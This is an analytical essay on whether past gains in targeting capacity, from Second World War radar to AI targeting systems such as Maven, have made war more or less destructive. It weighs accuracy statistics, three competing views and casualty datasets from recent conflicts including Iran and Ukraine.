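# What past gains in targeting capacity imply about AI and the destructiveness of war

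## Targeting capacity, destructiveness and how the two are measured

Targeting is the work of finding things to attack, choosing among them and hitting them. Armed forces have become much better at it several times since 1940, with radar and radio navigation in the Second World War, guided bombs from the Vietnam War onward, armed drones after 2001 and, in the last few years, software that uses AI to pick likely targets out of drone and satellite images. Each gain might spare civilians, because fewer bombs would miss their targets and hit nearby homes. It might also lead forces to strike more often, because striking is easier. Or the equipment might matter less than what the attacker means to do to the people on the ground. The question is which of these expectations the record of past wars supports, and what that implies for wars fought with AI.

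Targeting capacity here means how well and how fast a force can find, identify, choose and hit targets. Destructiveness means the deaths and injuries a war causes, among soldiers as well as civilians, and the physical damage it does. Each has several parts, so measuring only one can easily lead to a mistaken conclusion about the whole.

### Four parts of targeting capacity

Targeting capacity has four parts: finding a possible target, identifying it correctly, hitting it, and the number of targets a force can handle in a day. Military definitions are similar. *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Markham and Schmitt 2013) defines precision as the ability to locate and identify a target, strike it accurately and in time, and work out afterwards whether to strike again. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes a longer sequence that the US Army's 18th Airborne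 Corps rehearses, in which soldiers find possible targets, identify them, locate them, filter them down to the lawful ones, rank them, assign them to firing units and fire. Filtering and ranking belong with identification, since they depend on what the target is and whether it should be attacked.

Past jumps in capacity each mainly improved one or two of these parts. Navigation aids and radar helped crews find targets. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), the official American study of what the bombing of Germany achieved, Britain's Royal Air Force gave up night attacks on German oil and aircraft plants early in the war because its crews could not locate them often enough. With new navigational techniques, part of the force went back to industrial targets in the second half of 1944.

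Guided bombs, which steer themselves or follow a laser spot after release, made bombing more accurate. In 1972 American F-4 jets could bring down a bridge span with 12.5 tons of laser-guided bombs, which Air & Space Forces Magazine puts at 95 percent below the Second World War standard. Satellite guidance later removed the need for clear skies.

Drones again made targets easier to find and, because they can circle over one place for hours, gave analysts a better chance of identifying who was there. They also produced more video than anyone could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Similarly, the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a special operations task force that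 reached three hundred raids a month and could no longer manage the documents, hard drives and phones it was capturing.

AI addresses that bottleneck. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, puts feeds from many sensors on one map, and computer-vision models mark objects that look like targets. Probasco reports that in exercises, about 20 people using the system matched the output of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders want to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. CSIS credits the system with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before.

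The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds the platform, declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how the platform had performed in the war, so its contribution to the tempo is an inference. Opening-day strikes also draw on target lists prepared in advance, and after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

### Accuracy and the number of bombs

Hitting is the part with a standard measure. The circular error probable, or CEP, is the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the weapons land. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions around the aim point, in the familiar bell-shaped pattern, then one number is enough to give the chance of landing within any distance. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, derives the formula:

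P = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

P is the chance that one bomb lands within a distance r of the aim point. When r equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and P is one half, which matches the definition of the CEP.

The formula also gives the CEP when P and r are known. The Bombing Survey estimated that about 20 percent of the bombs American crews aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aim point, which implies a CEP of about 1,760 feet. In the best month, February 1945, the share was 70 percent, which implies a CEP of about 760 feet.

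At a CEP of 1,760 feet, one bomb has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of hitting a target with a radius of 50 feet, such as a large building. If each bomb hits or misses independently of the others, the chance that n bombs all miss is (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that a single bomb hits. Reducing that to 0.1, for 90 percent confidence of at least one hit, takes about 4,100 bombs. At a CEP of 30 feet, a single bomb has an 85 percent chance of hitting, and two are enough to reach the same confidence.

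| CEP | Where the figure comes from | Chance that one bomb lands within 50 feet | Bombs for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 feet | B-17 bomber, Second World War, in Markham and Schmitt | 0.016% | about 14,500 |
| 1,760 feet | US bombing in Europe overall, from the Bombing Survey | 0.056% | about 4,100 |
| 760 feet | The same, February 1945 | 0.3% | about 770 |
| 420 feet | US average at the start of the Vietnam War | 1% | about 235 |
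| 42.9 feet | Satellite-guided JDAM bomb, as specified | 61% | 3 |
| 30 feet | Roughly the goal that led to the laser-guided bomb | 85% | 2 |
| 20 feet | JDAM, in Markham and Schmitt | 99% | 1 |

The Vietnam average and the 30-foot goal, which a US Air Force colonel set in 1965, come from Air & Space Forces Magazine. The JDAM is a tail kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. Its two rows differ because Markham and Schmitt put its CEP at under 20 feet, while its specification required only 42.9 feet. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Precision*, a weapon counts as precise only if it hits within 9.9 feet, so by its specification the JDAM is only "near-precision".

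For a target much smaller than the CEP, the number of bombs needed rises with the square of the CEP, so halving the CEP cuts the number to a quarter. Increasing explosive power helps much less. Washburn calculates that doubling a nuclear warhead's yield multiplies its effect on a hard target by 1.6, while halving the CEP multiplies it by 4. A force that aims well can therefore use smaller bombs as well as fewer.

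The case that accuracy makes bombing more humane rests on the damage done by bombs that miss. In 1942 the planning paper *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, written for the US Army Air Forces, allotted 1,728 bombs to the Goldenberg power station in Germany. The planners expected 264 to hit its buildings and the other 1,464 to land elsewhere, and they wrote of "a tremendous amount of incidental damage". They also assumed an average error of 1,000 feet, which turned out to be optimistic.

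The bomb counts are rough. The B-17s flew in formation and their bombs fell in patterns, so crews tended to miss together, and the rule for independent bombs no longer holds. Washburn calls an error shared by all the shots a bias, which puts the impacts close together in the wrong place. CEP also depends on cloud, smoke and anti-aircraft fire as well as on the weapon. The historian Hallion, in *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare*, says that only 7 percent of the US Eighth Air Force's bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aim point in the autumn of 1944, a few months before the record February. That implies a CEP of about 3,100 feet. Hallion also gives the often-quoted figure of 9,070 bombs for a 90 percent chance of hitting a target of 60 by 100 feet in the Second World War. By Washburn's formula, that many bombs would give about two chances in three.

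### The right place and the right target

CEP measures how far bombs land from where they were aimed, not whether they should have been aimed there. During the invasion of Afghanistan, US aircraft twice attacked warehouses of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Markham and Schmitt note that the missiles landed exactly where the crews aimed them. In a misidentification like this, the attacker hits what they aimed at but is wrong about what it is.

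The deadliest recent example is the American missile strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the neighboring naval base, although a fence had gone up between them about a decade earlier, and officers drew up the target from that listing, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. At least 165 people died, and a smaller CEP would not have saved any of them. This account rests on press reports of a preliminary US inquiry. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

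Misidentification can be hard to distinguish from collateral damage, which is harm to civilians from a strike on a real military target. In 1991, American bombs killed several hundred people in a Baghdad bunker. Hallion describes the bunker as a command post that civilians were using as a shelter, which would make the deaths collateral damage. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, call the attack a mistaken bombing of a shelter that killed more than 400 people, which would make it a case of misidentification.

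Even against a genuine military target, accuracy protects only people outside the blast around the aim point. People inside the targeted building are more likely to die when the CEP is small.

### Counting the dead

For civilians, the pieces fit together in a simple sum:

civilian deaths = (strike volume × harm per strike) + indirect deaths

Strike volume is the number of strikes a force makes in a period, and harm per strike is the number of civilians those strikes kill directly, divided by strike volume. Multiplying the two gives direct civilian deaths by definition, so the formula isn't evidence about any war, but it shows why an argument about those deaths needs both terms. Suppose 100 strikes kill two civilians each, and better weapons then cut that to one, but the force now makes 300 strikes. Harm per strike halves, yet deaths rise from 200 to 300. If the tenfold rise that CSIS describes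 held through a whole war of the same length, harm per strike would have to fall by more than nine tenths for direct deaths to fall. The rise need not hold, because a force with a fixed list of targets might get through it in a tenth of the time and stop. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether the list stays fixed.

Harm per strike is an average, so an attacker can lower it without sparing anyone, by making the same strikes on towns and adding a few hundred on empty depots. For the calculation to cover a whole war, "strike" has to mean any attack, including those with rifles and machetes.

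Direct deaths come from the violence itself, such as blast, fragments, bullets and fire. Indirect deaths come from the disease, hunger, cold and lost medical care that war causes. Destroyed buildings cause both kinds. Someone crushed by a falling ceiling has died directly, even if no part of the weapon touched them, while someone who dies of pneumonia that winter because their house has no roof has died indirectly. An accurate bomb on a power station at night may kill nobody that day, and if patients die weeks later because a hospital has lost electricity or clean water, their deaths will probably never be recorded as results of the strike. Harm per strike therefore tends to understate the harm from accurate attacks on infrastructure that a city needs to survive. Researchers usually have to estimate indirect deaths from the gap between total deaths and the deaths expected in peacetime, which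 is much less reliable than counting bodies.

Deaths are only part of a war's destructiveness. The Bombing Survey estimated that Allied bombing killed about 300,000 German civilians, wounded 780,000 and left 7.5 million homeless, or about 25 for each civilian killed.

### Telling technology from policy

If harm per strike falls from one war to the next, the later force may have had better weapons. It may also have had stricter rules of engagement (its own orders on whom it may attack, when, and at what risk to civilians) or a lower collateral damage threshold (the number of expected civilian deaths a commander may accept in one strike), or it may have fought in less populated areas.

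To attribute a change in deaths to a new targeting system, one would want a comparison in which the equipment changed but the orders did not. One force would attack the same kinds of target in similar places under the same rules, and some units would get the system earlier than others for reasons unrelated to how dangerous their sector was. Someone other than the attacker would have to count the dead, using the same method before and after. The count would also have to include strikes that nobody would have ordered with the old equipment. Hallion, who admires guided weapons, says that they let leaders use force closer to civilians than ever before, and that in 1991 they made coalition leaders comfortable with attacks deep inside major cities. A comparison limited to targets that both generations of weapon could attack would leave those strikes out.

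The effects of weapons and orders are hard to separate because the two usually change together. Markham and Schmitt observe that in counterinsurgencies like those in Iraq and Afghanistan, air forces usually hold civilian harm far below what the law allows, so good weapons and strict orders arrived together. In March 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the Iran campaign "the most lethal and precise" in the history of air power and added, "No stupid rules of engagement" (quoted in The Intercept, 2026). Weapons and orders were again changing together, but this time the weapons were becoming more precise while the orders became looser. The Bombing Survey had the same difficulty in 1945, when it could not separate the effect of the later city raids on German production from the other causes of its decline. The closest thing to an experiment is a force that changes its orders during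 a war but keeps its weapons, or two forces that drop the same bombs under different orders.

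## Three views of what better targeting does to war

The backers of Project Maven, the Pentagon program that began in 2017 and led to the Maven Smart System, wanted to make warfare faster and larger in scale. The journalist Katrina Manson told Democracy Now! in March 2026 that they also hoped AI would make strikes more accurate and protect civilians. Campaigners expected AI to harm civilians instead.

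People have disagreed in this way about earlier weapons too, and they have taken three main positions. On the protective view, better targeting spares civilians. On the expansion view, it makes war more destructive, because strikes become cheaper, target lists grow and wars drag on. On the intent view, the attacker's aims, hatreds and institutions determine how much a war destroys, and leaders use new equipment to pursue the policies they already have. Few writers hold only one of these views, and some of the best evidence for one comes from people arguing for another.

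### The protective view

Phillip Meilinger, a retired US Air Force pilot with a doctorate in military history, compares air attack with other ways of killing. According to the historian Gil Elliot, small arms killed 24 million noncombatants in twentieth-century wars, artillery and naval guns 18 million, and air attack fewer than 2 million. In *Sanctuary from Above* (2015), Meilinger quotes a former Human Rights Watch expert who called airpower "probably the most discriminate weapon that exists". The argument is strongest when a government is going to fight anyway, because accurate bombs may then replace an artillery barrage or a siege that starves the weakest people in a city first.

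Elliot's totals cannot show which weapon discriminates best, since a weapon that armies seldom use will kill few people however crude it is. Meilinger also gives a rate for Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007, when coalition aircraft made 5,342 strikes with major munitions and Human Rights Watch found 35 that harmed civilians, or about 0.7 percent. In 33 of the 35, ground troops were under fire and had called for help, so nobody had vetted the target in advance. Meilinger concludes that governments can spare civilians by keeping their own troops off the ground, but does not give the number of strikes that were planned in advance, so the figures don't show that planned strikes were safer.

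The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, extends the argument from single bombs to whole campaigns, saying that a force with accurate weapons needs to fire fewer of them "to create the same military advantage". Its example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which US aircraft attacked for seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. AI could add to the gain by searching hours of drone video for civilians whom commanders would otherwise miss, and robots that scout ahead of a patrol could give soldiers time to hold their fire. Since wasted force is also expensive, the US government sees military efficiency and humanitarian protection as goals that support each other. The paper assumes that commanders want the same military advantage as before, and does not consider that they may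 want more once each strike costs less.

Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for US commanders in Afghanistan, makes a more careful case. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) use several thousand incidents to identify mistakes that software could catch. Software could alert a crew fixated on its target that someone has walked into the area, or point out a car that was not there when planners estimated the casualties. It could also warn that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew began following, or recognize a red cross or red crescent on a roof, which the Australian military has tried in field experiments.

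Most of these tools address misidentification and unnoticed bystanders, problems that a smaller CEP does not solve. In a later study of more than 2,000 cases, CNA (2024), the research organization where Lewis works, sorted the causes of civilian harm into four kinds, which do not include bombs missing their targets: failures of communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian surroundings, false assumptions, and not looking for ways to reduce the harm. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) suggests that large AI models could fill gaps in analysts' thinking if they supplement the analysts rather than replace them.

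But Lewis and Ilachinski's best numbers are about orders. After commanders in Afghanistan tightened their guidance on air strikes and checkpoints in 2009, civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and kept falling. Harm per operation also fell where it could be measured. This is good evidence that a force can cut harm per strike, and Lewis and Ilachinski attribute the drop to new guidance rather than new weapons. They doubt that militaries will build the protective tools, because militaries buy equipment to hit targets more effectively, and they call what remains "a matter of will".

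Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes an existing tool of this kind, Palantir software that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The user chooses the radius, the lists to search and the number of checks. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, welcomes such tools and complains that in 2015 a target in Syria could take more than 45 days to approve, because some rules required certainty that no civilian would be hurt. A tool that gives commanders this assurance sooner would protect civilians near each target and also let more strikes go ahead. Deptula does not expect such a tool to be used in a war with China, where there might be thousands of targets a day.

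### The expansion view

In 2024 Amos Fox, a doctoral candidate at the University of Reading, named the expansion view the precision paradox. In this view, when a strike hits its target but does not have the intended effect, the attacker strikes again or sends in ground troops, and each further attack kills more civilians and ruins more buildings. Repeated across a front, this turns a war that was supposed to be quick into one of attrition. In the opening weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States attacked 13 senior Iraqi leaders and killed none of them, while more than 100 bystanders died. In Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters tunneled from building to building, so a bomb could hit the right house and the fighters would turn up in the next one.

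Suppose each attack on a target kills h civilians on average and succeeds with probability s, and the attacker repeats it until it succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance, this takes 1/s attacks on average, so the expected number of civilian deaths per target is h/s. A guided bomb that kills two civilians per attack and works one time in four would kill eight per target on average. An unguided bomb that kills ten per attack and works equally often would kill forty. Follow-up strikes therefore make precise campaigns deadlier than their advocates promise, but unguided bombs need follow-ups too. Precision raises the total only if it also leads attackers to go after targets, or fight in places, that they would otherwise have left alone, or if it prolongs the war.

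Fox concedes that nobody can fight Mosul again with unguided bombs to compare the results, so he calls the paradox a heuristic rather than a law. He also accepts that the claims for precision hold up better in counterterrorism than in conventional war. Fox sets policy and tactics aside at the start, yet he blames part of Mosul's destruction on a tactical choice, the "morale strikes" in which coalition aircraft bombed unimportant objects to encourage Iraqi troops to advance. His claim that precision strikes have never brought a war to a timely end is also hard to reconcile with Kosovo in 1999, where the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic gave in after 78 days of NATO bombing.

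*Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College, cites the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that more efficient coal engines raised the demand for coal because cheaper power attracted new uses. Cheap strikes could likewise add targets on which nobody would have used a scarce missile. This isn't certain to happen, because more efficient engines raise total coal use only if the new uses burn more coal than is saved on the old ones.

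Shereshevsky (2026) argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that AI could enormously increase destruction in war without a single unlawful strike. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy fighters and military objects but do not require them, and armies have left many lawful targets alone, sometimes out of conscience or prudence and sometimes because they could not get to them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day. Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical, not a finding.

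The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett think the idea of a lawful target is expanding. Their Lieber Institute paper *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) uses "warification" for the process by which people, places and technologies outside war come to count as part of it. If software flags a vehicle for moving oddly, or a building because suspected militants live there alongside civilians, more things become open to attack. The result, they write, is "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets". They cite about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in Iran as evidence that AI has not made war precise, but a death toll cannot show that without a count of the strikes.

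Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that AI lets forces attack at a speed and scale that can make real precautions difficult or impossible. Many lawyers add that officers will defer to the machine. An experiment by Shereshevsky and two colleagues found the reverse: participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from a software system than when it came from intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were likely to die. Giving participants more detail closed the gap. Shereshevsky urges caution about the result, which comes from a single experiment. Officers in a war may also have a long queue of targets, and they could check each one less carefully even if they trusted the machine no more than before.

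### The intent view

Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, examined each step of the Israeli targeting process to see where software might lower or raise the number of deaths. At most steps, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds a setting that people choose, such as how sure the system must be before it marks a person as a militant, how many bystanders a commander may kill, or how large a bomb to use. Even a precise, satellite-guided 2,000-pound bomb can kill people hundreds of meters away. The same software would reduce misidentification if the standard of certainty were strict, but could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate if it were lax. Sylvia concludes that such failures "must be blamed solely on human choices". RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* likewise notes that guided munitions let the Israeli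 military limit or expand destruction "at will".

Other writers look at the institutions behind the settings. Bales and Mutschler write in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, "Precision does not create restraint. Political systems do." In Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, a former staff member of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence argues that tools for protecting civilians are feasible but unfunded. The Pentagon put more than $13 billion into AI in its 2026 budget, apparently without any program for protecting civilians. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* attributes the Minab school strike to human rather than machine error, probably made worse by cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff.

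Law is one of these institutions. Commanders called the war against the Islamic State the most precise air campaign in history, but the monitoring group Airwars has corroborated evidence that coalition strikes killed between 8,252 and 13,157 civilians. In *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Andresen sees no evidence that the strikes were generally unlawful and blames the rules themselves, which were written on the assumption that fighters and civilians would mostly be in different places.

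The intent view is easier to defend as a claim about blame than as a claim about causes. People make choices in every war, including wars in which a new system made the choice possible, so pointing to human choices does not show that the system made no difference. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, the technology reporter Brian Merchant argues that the problem is what AI lets militaries do, and that it gives them "a rationale to be more violent". If a rationale makes violence easier to order, the technology has an effect. The causal claim depends on what the same leaders would have done without the technology, which Shereshevsky leaves open for city wars between bitter enemies.

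### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations on four points.

| Point of dispute | Protective view | Expansion view | Intent view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does harm per strike fall when policy stays fixed? | Yes, as misses and mistakes become rarer | Less than promised, because haste uses up the gain | Only if the policy is to spare civilians |
| Does strike volume rise enough to cancel the gain? | No, the same aims take fewer weapons | Yes, and wars last longer | Volume follows war aims, whatever the equipment |
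| Does poor targeting hold back those who mean to destroy? | Not reliably, and it makes restrained forces more destructive | Yes, it limits how much they can attack | No, they turn to cruder means |
| Does new capacity change the policy itself? | Yes, toward more care | Yes, toward longer target lists and looser standards | Rarely; leaders do what they already wanted |

A clear fall in harm per strike under unchanged orders would support the protective view, while level or rising harm per strike as the pace of strikes quickened would support the expansion view. Testing the intent view requires comparing two forces with the same weapons, one trying to spare civilians and the other trying to punish them. If the view is right, harm per strike should fall only for the first. Because of Fox's argument, deaths per target destroyed matter as well as deaths per strike. Low figures on both measures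 would not show that a punishing force had spared civilians if it aimed at power stations, where the deaths may be mostly indirect.

The figures people usually cite do not show whether growth in the number of strikes cancels the fall in harm per strike. Fox reports that guided weapons went from 8 percent of the munitions used in the 1991 Gulf War to 68 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but a share can rise while the number of strikes falls. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* does compare volumes, reporting that the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war, more than the campaign against the Islamic State reached in its first six months. But Deptula's planners waited 45 days for approval in the earlier campaign, so looser orders could explain part of the difference. A jump in volume soon after new equipment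 arrived, with aims and approval rules unchanged, would be much better evidence for the expansion view. If volume instead jumped after new orders, with the old equipment, that would favor the intent view.

Writers disagree about whether a force does more or less damage when it cannot find or hit what it wants. Meilinger argues that Britain meant to bomb precisely in the Second World War but ended up bombing whole cities, partly because its crews could not aim well enough at night. If so, poor capacity made the war more destructive. Shereshevsky treats the same kind of limit as a restraint on destruction. Elliot's figure of 24 million dead from small arms suggests that this restraint is weak when people are determined to kill, as would mass killings by forces with very simple weapons. But a high death toll does not prove that capacity made no difference, because the killers might have reached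 still more people with better information. The expansion view would be stronger if killing sped up, or reached people who had been able to hide, once the attackers had good lists or surveillance.

The last dispute is over whether weapons change what leaders are willing to do. Michael Schmitt argued in *Precision attack and international humanitarian law* (2005) that more precise weapons lead people to read the law as demanding more of an attacker, and that armed forces raise expectations further by advertising how discriminate their wars are. If so, rules of engagement should tighten as accuracy improves, and stay tight. Hegseth dismissed "stupid rules of engagement" in a campaign he also called the most precise ever, which is evidence against this as a general rule. Dorsey and Moffett expect rules to loosen instead, because people who hold a powerful tool look for problems to use it on.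 If either view is right, forces that get similar equipment should move in the same direction, whoever leads them. If some tighten their rules and others loosen them, and the direction follows changes of government or the course of the war, the intent view explains the pattern better.

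## Casualty datasets and the long-run deadliness of war

If better targeting had made war much deadlier or much less deadly, the change might show in death tolls. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program at Uppsala University (*UCDP*, 2026). Only one year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994 was deadlier. The program also counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946.

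Armed forces had more guided weapons, drones and targeting software in 2025 than ever before, so precision has not made war harmless. But a yearly death toll also depends on how many wars are being fought and who is fighting them. About 76,500 of the people killed in 2025 died in what UCDP calls one-sided violence, meaning deliberate attacks on civilians by a government or armed group. That was more than five times the 2024 figure, mainly because of massacres after a paramilitary force captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Another 14,500 people died in fights between groups such as drug cartels. The remaining 153,600 or so died in conflicts involving states, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

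### How the datasets count

UCDP builds its totals from single events, each with a date and a location that can be as exact as a village, according to Our World in Data's *Deaths in armed conflicts by region*. It counts an event only if the event caused at least one direct death and researchers can tie it to an organized group. A conflict enters the yearly list once it causes 25 battle-related deaths. UCDP's low, best and high estimates all exclude indirect deaths. Civilians who die in a strike on a military target count as battle-related deaths, so a rise in that category need not mean that more soldiers died. The German broadcaster DW wrongly described all of the roughly 245,000 deaths in 2025 as battle-related, when that total includes people killed in massacres.

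ACLED, an independent conflict monitor, codes events by time, place and the groups involved, including events in which nobody died. It generally takes the lower figure when reports conflict, and it does not separate civilians who died in a battle from the fighters. The Washington Post's *2025 was a year of heightened conflict* (2026) puts ACLED's total of deaths for 2025 at 240,000 or more. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) gives more than 255,000, using UCDP's data. The totals are close, but both datasets depend heavily on press and local reports, so both miss deaths that nobody reported.

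Other projects count only civilians. Airwars starts with a claim that a strike harmed someone, collects local reports, photographs and military statements about it, and gives a range of deaths. Iraq Body Count, which volunteers began during the 2003 invasion, counts violent civilian deaths in press reports and checks them against morgue, hospital and official records. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine include a death only when they have reasonable grounds to believe it happened as described, and they say the true number is higher. All three counts are minimums. Household surveys, which estimate deaths from a sample of families, gave totals several times larger than Iraq Body Count's for the same years, and researchers still dispute the largest of them.

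A minimum count can rise because people are recording more deaths. Phones and satellite images have made a death in a remote town much easier to document than it was in 1972, which makes recent wars look worse beside older ones. Very heavy bombing makes deaths harder to record, because it cuts power and communications and drives away the people who would have reported them. Harm per strike may therefore look lowest when strikes are most frequent.

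### Iran, June 2025

The disputed death toll from Israel's 12-day bombing of Iran in June 2025 shows how much civilian counts depend on who is classed as a civilian. As the bombing ended, Iran's health ministry reported at least 610 dead, all of them civilians (Shafaq News, *Over 600 civilians killed in Iran during 12-day war with Israel*). State media soon raised the total to 935, without giving a civilian figure. Human Rights Activists, a US-based group, had counted 1,190 dead, including 436 civilians, 435 military personnel and 319 people it had not identified as either (AP, *Iran raises death toll from war with Israel to more than 900*, 2025). The health minister then put civilian deaths at nearly 700 (The Caspian Post, *Iran’s Health Minister*). About two weeks later, a government spokesperson reported 1,062 dead, only 276 of them civilians (Shafaq News, *War toll in Iran*, 2025).

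The spokesperson's total is within 11 percent of the rights group's, but the civilian counts differ widely. Civilians were 26 percent of the dead by the spokesperson's figures. By the rights group's, they were between 37 percent, if all 319 unidentified people were military, and 63 percent, if none were. A study of Israeli precision could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which source it used. A government under attack may stress its civilian dead to win sympathy or, at other times, play them down to appear in control, while the attacker gains by describing the dead as fighters.

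ACLED counted 1,079 deaths as of March 2026, but Qadirli points out in *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* that this count covers every foreign attack on Iran in 2025. Strikes on Tehran's District 5 on 15 and 24 June put about 752,000 residents at risk, and ACLED shows no deaths from them. It shows about 62 and 80 deaths from two strikes on the less populous northern District 1. The District 5 strikes may have killed nobody, but ACLED would also show zero if no report tied a death there to a date and a place.

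Counting strikes is harder still. ACLED lists about 529 events for Iran in 2025, but one event can contain many bombs. For the larger war of 2026, *Between Missiles and Repression*, a report from the same rights group, HRANA, lists 6,324 incidents made up of 12,798 attacks. Harm per strike is about twice as high if incidents are counted as strikes than if attacks are. Militaries sometimes publish their own totals, but these usually count targets or bombs rather than strikes. Testing the protective view requires a long series of harm per strike under one definition, which doesn't exist for most wars.

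### Deadlier weapons and thinner armies

Soldiers' deaths are easier to compare over long periods, because armies keep records of their losses. In the 1960s the American military historian Trevor Dupuy built an index of how many people a weapon could kill or wound in an hour if they stood packed together in the open. The index rose enormously from the sword to the modern howitzer. Over the same centuries, the share of an army that became casualties in a day of battle fell, according to a chart in The Dupuy Institute's *Dispersion versus Lethality*. The Dupuy Institute quotes Dupuy as saying that losses in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war were similar to those in intense battles of the Second World War and lower than those in the First World War.

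Dupuy's explanation was that armies spread out. Suppose a shell kills or wounds everyone within an area of *a* square meters, and there are *d* soldiers per square meter. Each shell that lands among them causes about *a* × *d* casualties. If a new shell covers ten times the area, but the soldiers respond by spreading out over twenty times the area, each shell causes half as many casualties. The new shell is still effective, because it forces the enemy to give up the dense formations that once won battles.

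Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, puts more weight on how forces fight. Troops who use cover, hide, disperse and move under covering fire can survive modern weapons that would destroy troops who don't. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), Biddle calculated that Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about two per hundred in the First World War and three in the Second. He sees this as a steady increase of about 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year rather than a revolution.

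The calculation assumes that artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties and uses the Ukrainian defense ministry's count of them. If that count was double the true number, the estimate falls from eight to four, only slightly more than in 1945. If eight is right, artillery has become four times as deadly per round since 1918, a gradual but substantial change.

Biddle wrote in August 2023, before small drones did much of the killing. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that drones now inflict about 80 percent of battlefield casualties and supply 86 percent of the targeting data that Ukrainian commanders receive. Ukrainian forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Molloy calls this a structural shift. The shift doesn't settle the argument with Biddle, because drones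 could replace artillery as the main cause of death while total losses stayed the same.

The most recent loss figures come from one side, Ukraine, whose defense ministry said in October 2026 that its drones had killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). The ministry says it has video of every hit. h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026) gives the monthly numbers, which ranged from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March and were 32,739 in September. They hardly grew, although Ukraine's procurement agency had ordered four times as many drones as in the year before. Some of those drones may not have been delivered, and others may be for other tasks, but a level toll would also be expected if Russian troops were adapting about as fast as Ukraine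 added drones.

At the 2025 rate of drone use, 30,000 casualties a month would be at most 15 per hundred drones, about twice Biddle's figure for artillery. The comparison is rough because drones also attack vehicles, scout and carry supplies.

Troops are certainly spread more thinly in Ukraine than they were in the Second World War. The Dupuy Institute estimates 430 to 640 troops per kilometer of active front in Ukraine, against about 2,000 on the Western Front in that war and often more than 1,000 on the Eastern Front. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, agreed with Biddle that drones were "an evolution, not a revolution", but noted that they made it hard to mass forces or achieve surprise. In 2026, the US Army War College's online journal, War Room, was still publishing an argument against calling drones revolutionary. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* argues the opposite, that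 cheap drones in large numbers undermine the old principle of concentrating force. Both sides accept that drones have changed how armies move. Testing Dupuy's pattern would also require the number of Russian soldiers within reach of the drones each day, and nobody publishes a reliable count.

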